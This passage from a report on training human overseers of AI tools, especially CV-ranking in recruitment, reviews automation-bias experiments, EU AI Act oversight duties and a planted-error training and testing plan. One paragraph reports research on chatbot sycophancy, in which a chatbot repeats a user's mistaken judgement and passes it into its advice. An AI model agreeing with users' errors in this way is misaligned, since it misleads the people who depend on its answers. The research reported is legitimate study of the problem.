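Recording what reviewers change helps to find the cause of discriminatory outcomes. In the example, reviewers removed twice as many women as men and added three times as many men as women, so the employer should examine their decisions before blaming the tool. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends testing whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups than for others. A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. The review cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations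 tended to hire worse employees.

Monitoring can't replace individual review, because it comes too late for people already rejected. It also needs data that a fair process may hide from reviewers, so an employer that hides gender from its recruiters still needs to give someone else access to it. At Jobindex, gender was unknown for more than a fifth of the CVs, and the researchers had to infer it for over a third. Small employers may have too few applicants for any comparison, but a provider that collected final decisions from many customers could check them together.

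## Does training make people better at catching AI errors?

Physicians trained in AI literacy still follow wrong AI advice. In summer 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that errors planted in the AI's advice lowered the physicians' scores considerably.

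Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written patient cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and 22 to receive them with errors planted in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

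| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and in the first row even the most favourable end of that range is a loss of about eight points. The averages understate the effect of each planted error because half the cases contained none. If the two groups did equally well on those unaltered cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never read the wrong advice.

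The trial doesn't show what the course achieved, because every participant had taken it. These physicians lost 14 points on average. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the course halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* in the AEA RCT Registry, the aim was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, and a trained group is a demanding test of that. An employer can conclude that a 20-hour course doesn't make people immune to automation bias, but not that such a course is useless.

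### A warning light on each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study by the same team, which changed what trained physicians saw on the screen. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. This time both groups received the errors, but only one received a "nudge", a design feature that steers people's attention while leaving the choice to them.

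ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces the trial's registration, describes the two parts of the nudge:

- At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- Beside each recommendation, they saw a coloured confidence signal. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three models were fully confident.

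The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score covers all six cases, so the gain could have come from catching more errors, making better use of correct advice, or both.

Unlike a general warning, a coloured signal differs from case to case, so a physician who sees five green lights and one red knows which case to check most closely. But the signal's accuracy depends on the models that produce it, and planted errors may be unusually easy for them to recognise. GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations that the researchers had deliberately altered. It may well be confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may make the same ones. The benefit could therefore be smaller with errors that arise naturally.

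All the physicians in this trial had at least ten hours of training, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. The nudge therefore added to any benefit from the training, but the trial couldn't measure that benefit because it, too, had no untrained group.

### Practising with a tool that fails

Psychologists in Berlin compared kinds of training more than a decade before the release of ChatGPT. Their participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening gauges and graphs.

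*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an early experiment in which a diagnostic aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the gauges any more often than the others when it reported no fault.

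Bahner and her co-authors then tested the opposite kind of failure with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults. In the test, the aid detected nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults.

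Practice with missed faults taught students to watch only for missed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Similarly, a recruiter who has practised on wrongly low scores may still not look for a forged certificate that the CV tool failed to flag, so an employer would have to include both kinds of error in the training.

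The group that had only been warned also learned quickly once the aid had failed. When the aid missed a second fault, 22% of this group overlooked it, compared with 18% of the others. People who practise with failures may therefore learn in advance what they would otherwise learn from their first real one. That is still valuable if the first failure harms a patient. It matters more in hiring, where recruiters may learn nothing from the first failure because they seldom find out that an applicant they never invited was good.

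A larger experiment found that experiencing a wrong diagnosis does make people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 engineering students the same kind of task. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand and received a warning to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had received the early wrong diagnosis, 2 followed the final one, compared with 9 of the other 44.

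Five of those eleven had opened every gauge they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but most of the five apparently didn't take in what they saw. Similarly, a log can record that a recruiter opened each CV, but not whether she thought about the contents.

These results seem to conflict with a much-cited review from the same period. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The two are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since the fall from nine people in 44 to two was large but did not reach zero.

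Showing staff an AI tool's failures can also make them underestimate it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants first watched an AI tool that draws diagrams make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of tasks. The more errors they saw, the less they were willing to pay to use the tool afterwards. That reaction is sensible if the examples are representative, but training that concentrates on a good tool's rare mistakes could leave staff believing that it fails much more often than it does.

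### What a short lesson changes

Most workplace training explains how AI works and where it goes wrong but gives people no practice with failures. Researchers can judge this training by whether people afterwards know more, feel more confident, reject more wrong advice or reject more correct advice. Training can succeed on one measure and fail on another, so an employer learns little from a quiz at the end of a course.

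Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured all four in the same people. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a fuller text, which pupils spent about four minutes on. The fuller text explained that the system predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations with examples, and gave advice on using it. Both groups then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

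| Outcome | Brief introduction (17 pupils) | Fuller lesson (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Feels better informed about how ChatGPT works (scale of 1 to 4) | 2.77 | 3.37 |
| Feels better informed about its limitations and risks (1 to 4) | 2.77 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.58 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

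Only the first and last differences in the table are statistically significant. The pupils felt they understood ChatGPT better, and they rejected almost twice as many of its correct answers. The fall in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance.

The lesson apparently made the pupils more suspicious without making them better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Their sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, was about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it. The study is too small to establish that the ability declined, but there is no sign of improvement.

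With a more accurate tool, the lesson would make people reject more correct recommendations for each extra error they caught. Suppose the tool gives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the lesson changes people's behaviour by the same amounts as in the experiment. They would catch about four more errors and reject about 168 more correct recommendations.

Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help the pupils much either. They did so 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), while guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25%. To benefit from their doubts, they would have needed to be better at the puzzles, and a lesson about ChatGPT could not teach them that.

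The results for slowing down were similarly mixed. Pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over correct recommendations rejected more of them. These are correlations, so pupils who found a puzzle hard may have both taken longer and doubted the recommendation.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found much the same with a simple instruction to be sceptical. Their 131 participants sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Some heard that the system was good but could make errors. Others also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to such errors and that they should remain cautious. The cautioned group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, which is no real difference. But the cautioned group gained slightly less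 from correct advice. The experiment had four versions, and the instruction seemed to help in only one.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and one by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Chiang and Yin warned people that the system performed worse on unfamiliar data. This warning may have worked because people learned when to doubt the system, whereas "AI can be wrong" applies equally to every output. That explanation is a guess, because no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of warning.

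### Lessons that include practice

A longer lesson with practice produced more promising results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. The workshop explained why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

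The trained pupils accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, while both groups accepted good prompts about equally often. When trained pupils used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also distinguished more clearly between the answers that good and poor prompts produced. Their final scores were only a little higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

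Even here, the evidence that training improves discrimination is weak. Trained pupils had a *d′* of 0.53 for telling good prompts from poor ones, compared with 0.28 for untrained pupils, but the difference could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference when pupils replaced a good prompt with their own. Untrained pupils who did this lost about four points out of 20 on that problem, while trained pupils lost nothing. Training may therefore reduce the harm from an unnecessary rejection, which is useful to an overseer who has to produce a better answer after rejecting the tool's.

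The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may already have differed in ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The comparison is therefore less reliable than a randomised trial, and its results may not apply to recruiters or nurses because the participants were teenagers solving ungraded problems.

The pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and how well they thought they understood it had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). People who feel competent after a course may therefore still lack the skill.

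### Learning to use AI is different from learning to check it

Many AI courses teach people to write better prompts. An experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group suggests that this can make the tool more useful without making users better at noticing its mistakes. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes how researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The experiment took place in 2023, and current models are far more capable.

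About half the consultants developed a new shoe, a task that GPT-4 did well. The instruction raised the average quality of their work slightly, from 5.68 to 5.86 on a ten-point scale. The other half recommended which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to reach the wrong conclusion unless the consultant noticed crucial details in interview notes.

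| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who had received instruction were the fastest and wrote the most coherent recommendations, but they were wrong most often. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred the least accurate group. The gap between 71% and 60% could be chance, since a simple test gives about an 8% probability of a difference at least that large if the instruction had no effect. But it's hard to read these figures as evidence that lessons in prompting help people catch errors.

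Prompting lessons can improve the advice a chatbot gives. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A lesson in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat a user's incorrect ranking. But users' errors still spread into its answers in other ways, and made both its advice and the users' final results worse. An overseer who wrongly tells a chatbot "this candidate seems weak" and then asks for its opinion may therefore get an answer that reflects her own mistake.

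### What remains untested at work

Practice with failures is the best supported of these kinds of training. It had large effects compared with groups that had received a warning, so the practice itself must have added something. It probably helps mainly with the kinds of failure that people practised on, though. There is little evidence that a general warning helps on its own, and short lessons have produced contradictory results. Instruction in prompting has helped people use AI but has not been shown to help them check it.

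Feedback on people's own errors is promising, but none of these experiments tested it separately. In the 2008 Berlin experiment, participants recorded the faults they noticed during training and were told after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from encountering the failures and how much from the feedback. Peters and Scharlau's results suggest that feedback matters. After a phase in which the advice became much less accurate, their participants performed no better than before. They had been told whether their answers were right during practice, but the published procedure mentions no such feedback during the main task.

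Nobody knows how long any benefit lasts. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, the longest interval in any of these comparisons. The Berlin students worked for at most two hours between the aid's first wrong diagnosis and its last. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after its first error and slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it carefully.

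Real work also has far longer runs of correct output. The Berlin students saw at most 20 correct diagnoses in a row, while a recruiter whose tool is wrong once in a thousand cases might see several hundred correct results before the next error. The physicians and consultants were real professionals, but they worked on invented cases in a single session and knew they were in a study. None of these experiments followed trained and untrained employees through their ordinary work with a tool that is usually right.

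An employer with enough staff could run such a test by training a randomly chosen half first and planting errors in everyone's work some weeks later. The test would need more people than most of these studies had. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60% in the share of errors caught, each group would have to encounter about 170 planted errors. At five errors per person, that means at least 34 people in each group, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Puppart and Aru's two groups saw 76 and 68 wrong recommendations, so their study could easily have missed an improvement of that size. The employer would also have to count the correct outputs that people rejected, because people might catch more errors only by becoming more suspicious of every output.

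## What should training in human oversight contain?

An employer can build a course for overseers around Article 14(4) of the AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text of the article lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give overseers, from understanding the system to stopping it. The article covers the provider's design and does not prescribe a course, but a recruiter who has never practised reversing a ranking will get little use from a button that does it.

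The table suggests what a recruiter who oversees a CV-ranking tool could learn, practise and demonstrate for each ability.

| Ability | Knowledge | Exercise | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | The tool's purpose, the data it reads and its known weaknesses | Change one detail in a fictitious CV, predict the new score, then run the tool | Most predictions are right, and she notices when a batch of scores looks abnormal |
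| Stay aware of automation bias | People follow wrong advice and overlook what a tool did not flag, usually without realising it | Judge some files alone and similar ones with scores, then compare the results | Wrong scores on the screen barely reduce her accuracy |
| Interpret the output | What the score measures and what it leaves out | Explain a ranking to a colleague who plays a rejected applicant | The explanation agrees with the file and the provider's documentation |
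| Reject or reverse | When to override, and how to reach a better decision | Decide on a mixture of right and wrong outputs, with a written reason for each override | Errors caught, correct outputs rejected, and overrides that led to the right result |
| Intervene or stop | How to pause the tool, what happens to open applications, and whom to tell | Respond to a simulated fault that affects a whole vacancy | She stops the tool before any rejection goes out and writes a usable report |

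Automation bias is the hardest of these to teach, because people seldom notice it in themselves, as the interviews in the knee MRI experiment showed. A recruiter may learn more from her own results than from a warning. Suppose she judges 16 of 20 difficult files correctly when she works alone, but only 11 of 20 similar files when the tool shows a wrong score. She can go through the nine mistakes with a trainer and look for where she stopped relying on the CV. She should also see how much the correct scores helped her, or she may conclude that it is safest to ignore the tool.

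Practice in overriding an AI score has to end with a decision about the applicant, because a recruiter who rightly distrusts a score of 38 still has to decide whether to invite the person.

Article 14 requires a stopped system to come to a halt "in a safe state". A forklift is usually safe when it stands still, but for a CV-ranking tool the employer has to define the safe state. If a recruiter pauses the ranking and the software keeps sending rejection emails based on yesterday's scores, the system has not stopped safely. In a better-defined safe state, all applications would stay open, no messages would go out, and recruiters would read the files themselves until somebody had fixed the fault.

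### What the authorities recommend

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) contains the most specific official list. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so private employers can use it but need not follow it. The table compares it with the German regulator's advice and the Commission's 2025 questions and answers, which both concern the general duty to support AI literacy.

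| | EDPS | Bundesnetzagentur | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Capabilities, limits and possible failures; ethical decision-making; automation bias | Basics of data and AI; then the organisation's own systems and their risks; then training for particular roles | What AI is; the organisation's role; the risks of its systems; what each group still needs to know |
| Exercises | Scenarios that include known failures | Use cases or role play, as examples | No set format |
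| Checking the result | Test people without the system; insert anomalies where this is safe | Evaluate regularly whether the measures met their objectives | No duty to measure employees' knowledge |

The German regulator's three stages work well as a sequence. Everyone takes the first, people who use a particular system also take the second, and overseers need all three. The regulator says its list is neither binding nor exhaustive. It recommends combining technical, legal and ethical content in as much depth as each person's role requires.

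According to the 2025 text of the Commission's answers, asking staff to read a system's instructions may well be ineffective and insufficient. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU*, a legal guide to the original Article 4, adds that this is especially likely when the instructions use technical terms that some employees can't follow. In its example of adequate knowledge, which is close to the recruiter's case, staff who use a CV-screening tool must understand how to operate it, how it can introduce bias and how to reduce that risk.

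The Commission has apparently updated its answers since the amendment. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, dates the latest version to 27 July 2026, the day the new Article 4 took effect. OKDiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización*, a Spanish news article about the amended duty, reports advice very similar to that of 2025. Companies whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate should still tell them about specific risks such as hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. An employer that based its course on the older answers therefore probably needn't start again, but it should delete any claim that the law requires a "sufficient level" of literacy. The Commission was still preparing official examples, based on a repository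 of more than 40 initiatives by companies and public bodies.

The EDPS's scenarios come closest to the training with the best experimental support, in which people practise with a tool that fails. However, the checklist doesn't cite studies for them. The Berlin students improved only at the kind of failure they had practised, so a course based entirely on known failures may leave recruiters unprepared for a new kind of error.

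There is less advice on repeating the training. The EDPS lists a refresher only for top management. For the people who use the system, it expects employers to add lessons from past failures to the training and to re-evaluate oversight when the system changes. The Bundesnetzagentur suggests refreshers when the systems or their uses change, and Interface proposes reviewing an overseer's competence at least once a year. None of them gives evidence for a particular interval.

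Employers also cannot buy a course with proven results. In the version of their Interface brief that still treats the amendment as a proposal, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) write that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme doing what Article 4 calls for. They omit that sentence from the version revised for the final law, but still call for validated ways to measure learning. Both versions cite a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that the validated ones were built for students or the general population. Such a test could show that a recruiter understands machine learning, but is unlikely to show whether she would notice a CV the tool had misread. In both versions, Velasco, Pal and Schneider therefore advise against certificates for now, because these could encourage box-ticking and lend credibility to untested courses.

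### Staff, overseers and managers

Interface divides people by what they do with AI, regardless of seniority. Everyone gets baseline training, people whose jobs require a particular tool learn its limits, and those who operate or oversee high-risk systems need the deepest knowledge. All the recruiters who work with the CV ranking would therefore need the highest level, even if only one of them can suspend the tool. This is sensible because that person relies on the others' reports.

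For staff who use general tools such as chatbots, an hour or two may be enough. They need to know which tools the employer allows, what information they must not enter, that fluent text can contain invented facts, and whom to ask when something looks wrong. A trainer could give them an AI-drafted job advertisement with a false salary and an invented licence requirement, and ask them to check it against the hiring manager's brief. Free courses can cover the general part. Interface mentions Finland's *Elements of AI*, which has attracted more than two million enrolments, but enrolment figures don't measure whether its graduates catch more errors.

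Overseers need what Cabral calls specialised knowledge of the system they oversee, which general technical expertise does not replace. In its 2025 answers, the Commission accepts that people with a degree or experience in AI development are normally AI-literate, but tells employers to consider whether these people also know the organisation's own systems and the legal and ethical issues. For example, a software engineer who can explain how a ranking model works may not know what makes a good warehouse supervisor.

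Interface has no separate level for managers who set workloads and targets but never open the tool. These managers need one, because they can undo a recruiter's training by allowing forty seconds per file. The EDPS includes top management in its checklist, and the Commission offers its own managers a separate set of AI courses. A manager's course could be short and consist mostly of exercises. In one, the manager has 300 applications and a recruiter with four free hours, enough to read 80 files at three minutes each. The manager has to decide which 80 the recruiter should read and what to do about the rest. In another, one recruiter overrides 2% of rankings and a colleague overrides 12%. The trainer asks who is the better overseer, and the right answer is that nobody can tell without knowing how often each was right.

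In a small firm, one person may do all of these jobs. A personnel officer who chooses the tool, reads the rankings and sets her own timetable should still work through the manager's exercises, since nobody else will tell her if the timetable is unrealistic.

### A training plan for recruiters

Suppose a company has twenty recruiters who use a CV-ranking tool. The plan below takes each of them about two working days, spread over several weeks. The times are illustrative. The last column shows whether each part is supported by experimental evidence, comes from official advice, or is a reasonable but untested precaution.

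| Part | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's data and limits | 2 hours | Official advice; little evidence that such knowledge is enough by itself |
| Judging files before seeing the score | 2 hours | Untested precaution; the EDPS advises testing people without the system |
| Written rules for overrides | 1.5 hours | Researchers' recommendation, untested |
| Practice with planted errors | 3 hours | Experiments with simulated systems; official advice on failure scenarios |
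| Stopping the tool and reporting a fault | 1 hour | Follows from Article 14(4); no evidence on how best to teach it |
| Final test | 5 hours | Official advice to evaluate training |
| Retraining after changes | As needed | Official advice; indirect evidence that models' biases change |

#### The tool's data and limits

Recruiters can understand a ranking tool without learning to program one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages, each of which suggests something to check.

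1. In parsing, the software extracts facts from the CV and the job description. Unusual layouts make this difficult, so the recruiter compares the extracted record with the original.
2. In representation, it converts the text into numbers. A tool that relies on keywords may not recognise "bookkeeping" as relevant to an accounting job.
3. In scoring, it calculates how well the two sets of numbers match, or asks a language model for a recommendation.
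4. In shortlisting, it ranks the applicants by score. Tiny differences can decide who falls below the cut-off.
5. The recruiter makes the final decision.

One common way to score a match is cosine similarity, which measures how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A simplified example with three skills is enough for training. Say the vacancy has the profile (2, 1, 1) for sales, spreadsheets and German. An applicant with the same profile scores 1. If the software misses her German certificate because it stands in a side column, her profile becomes (2, 1, 0) and her score falls:

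similarity = (2×2 + 1×1 + 1×0) / (√6 × √5) ≈ 0.91

If the applicants are closely matched, she could miss out on an interview because of that. An applicant with the profile (4, 2, 2) would also score 1, because the measure compares proportions and ignores totals. Real tools use far longer lists, and their numbers seldom correspond to single skills. Recruiters can still learn from the example that a score of 0.91 measures how similar two texts are and does not mean the applicant has a 91% chance of doing the job well.

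The provider may not be able to answer all of the recruiters' questions. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank, examined tools built on another company's language model. The firm that sells such a tool may lack information about the model, which makes the tool harder for its customers to oversee. Recruiters can find out some of what they need by testing the tool themselves. For example, they might run ten pairs of fictitious CVs that differ only in a two-year career break and note how the scores change. Ten pairs won't prove discrimination, but they may show the recruiters what to investigate further. Punzi and colleagues also point to FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in AI recruitment, which has published training programmes for professionals.

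#### Judging a file before seeing the score

In this exercise, the recruiter reads a CV with the score hidden, chooses "invite", "unsure" or "reject", and writes one sentence of reasons. Then she sees the score. If it doesn't match her choice, she has to find the fact that explains the difference before she changes her mind. She may discover that she or the tool overlooked a required licence.

This gives her her own opinion to compare with the tool's, but there is little evidence that it helps. The reviewers in the *EduPanel* study judged first and still missed more than half of the planted errors. The study did not test the other order, so they might have done even worse that way. At the Danish job portal, the fairest results came when recruiters saw the AI's recommendations first. That finding is about the order of two searches, not the order of reading a file and its score, but it is a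 reason not to assume that seeing the AI's suggestions late is always better.

Recruiters don't have time to work this way on all 300 files, but they could do it for 30, half of them close to the cut-off and half drawn at random from lower down. Doing this regularly would also keep them in practice at judging files unaided.

#### Written rules for overrides

A single page could give recruiters the guidance that the Joint Research Centre's interviewees asked for. It might tell them to depart from the ranking when:

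- the tool has missed or misread something that matters for the job;
- it has given credit for a qualification that the file does not support;
- the applicant explains something that the tool could not take into account;
- the employer is using the tool for a purpose the provider did not intend, in which case the recruiter should set aside the whole ranking.

The page cannot be a closed list of reasons for overriding an output, because Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation". A recruiter with a reason that isn't listed should be able to act on it, write it down and ask a colleague to read it. Writing the reason down and having a colleague read it also discourages overrides on the vague ground that a candidate would "fit in".

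Whatever her reason, the recruiter should apply it to every applicant. If she disregards a two-year gap for the applicant ranked 45th, she needs to look for other applicants with similar gaps. Otherwise her sympathy may help only the people whose stories she happened to read. The trainer can test this with pairs of files that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, shown in different sessions. Suppose a recruiter sees 20 pairs and treats 13 of them alike, but moves up only the man in six and only the woman in one. Even a recruiter with no preference would split seven pairs at least that unevenly about one time in eight. The employer should therefore be slow to accuse an individual and should look at the totals for all twenty recruiters.

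#### Practice with planted errors

Recruiters then work through 60 files, of which 12 contain planted errors. Six are wrong scores, for example where the tool has misread an applicant's experience. The other six are problems the tool failed to flag, such as a certificate dated before the course began. The final session should also include a kind of error that the trainer hasn't mentioned.

The recruiters learn after each file whether they were right, which their daily work rarely tells them.

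An error rate of one in five is artificially high. The trainer should tell recruiters this and give them the best available estimate of the tool's real error rate, or they may override far too many scores. For the same reason, some of the correctly scored files should look odd. For example, a low score for an impressive CV may be right if the job involves driving and the applicant has no driving licence.

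#### Stopping the tool and reporting a fault

For the drill, the trainer simulates an update that makes the tool lose the work history from every CV with two columns. The recruiter sees several experienced applicants near the bottom of the ranking and opens their extracted records, which show no work history. She should then pause the ranking, check that no rejections are waiting to go out, call the manager responsible, and find out which other vacancies the update affected.

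She also writes a report with a few example files, the scores they received, the time and the software version. A colleague who did not take part tries to reproduce the fault from the report alone, because if he can't, the provider probably couldn't either.

#### Retraining when the system changes

The EDPS points out that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. The training could even become harmful if recruiters still correct for a bias that has since reversed. Gao and colleagues found that racial gaps reversed in this way between the generations of language models they tested.

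To find out whether a change matters, the employer can run a fixed set of, say, 50 fictitious CVs through each new version before recruiters use it. If the ranking hardly changes, a short note may be enough. If applicants with foreign degrees drop fifteen places, the recruiters need to learn why and practise on new cases. Running the same set every month would also reveal changes the provider hasn't announced. Recruiters may need retraining when there is a new kind of vacancy or CVs arrive in a new language, even if the software stays the same.

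### Testing recruiters with planted errors

Every file in the final test needs a correct answer, which is hard to establish in hiring because experienced recruiters often disagree about who deserves an interview. The employer should therefore plant errors that people can verify, such as a licence that is in the CV but missing from the tool's record. Two experienced recruiters who did not write the files can assess them separately, and the employer can discard any file on which they disagree. The test should also allow the same three minutes per file as ordinary work, because results with ten minutes would not show how recruiters perform under their usual conditions.

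Suppose a recruiter finds 14 of 20 planted errors, a hit rate of 70%. Her long-run rate could be quite different, because 20 cases are few. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.7, *n* is 20, and *z* is 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. On this evidence, she might miss anywhere from about half of all errors to one in seven.

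A strict pass mark is therefore unfair. If the employer requires 15 out of 20, a recruiter who catches 80% of errors in the long run will still fail about one time in five. Improvement is also hard to prove, since a rise from 10 before the course to 14 afterwards could easily be luck. The trainer may learn more from the results for each type of error than from the total. If the recruiter found nine of ten bad scores but only five of ten unflagged problems, the next practice session should probably concentrate on unflagged problems.

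The test must also include correct outputs to measure false alarms. Twenty would not be enough, because even if she wrongly rejected none, her true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%. If she rejects four of 80 correct outputs, her measured rate is 5%, and the interval runs from about 2% to 12%. When each file calls for a yes/no decision, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs improves the results only if the tool is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time. Given the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone, that threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. An error rate of 5% falls within this range, so if the tool is wrong that often, a test of 100 files can't show whether this recruiter's review helps or harms.

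Results for the whole team are more precise. If twenty recruiters together find 280 of 400 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 65% and 74%. It should be somewhat wider, partly because everyone may have trouble with the same difficult file. The result is still accurate enough for the employer to see whether the course has serious gaps and to compare one version of the course with the next.

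Recruiters know that a test contains errors, so they probably look harder for them than they would in normal work. To measure everyday attention, the employer can plant errors in that work. One error per recruiter per week would give about 80 observations a month for a team of twenty. The EDPS recommends regular exercises of this kind, with a record of accuracy and speed, but only where they neither impair people's work nor affect individuals. In recruitment, that means no real applicant may lose a place because of the exercise. A fictitious applicant is safer than a false score on a real person's file, provided the software removes the invented CV before anyone sends an invitation. The employer should tell recruiters beforehand that such files will appear, but not when, and show them the answer the same day.

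## What do overseers need besides training?

A recruiter can do well in every training exercise and still be unable to prevent a bad decision if her manager discourages overrides, allows her a minute per file or judges her by how many files she closes. In its 2025 briefing, the EDPS adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Training alone can't create these conditions, because they depend on how the employer organises the work.

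### Authority, time and information

Some reviewers have no authority. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Some overseers have authority on paper that they can't use. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft consultation guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a manager who receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes how a reviewer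 may also have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. Busy reviewers will approve more often if they can do so with one click but have to write a page of reasons to override.

Lack of time can also make an overseer's authority useless. Suppose a tool makes 400 recommendations a day and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all would take 40 hours. One person who had to approve them all in a 7.5-hour shift would have about 68 seconds for each, with no breaks. Even three-minute reviews would take 20 hours.

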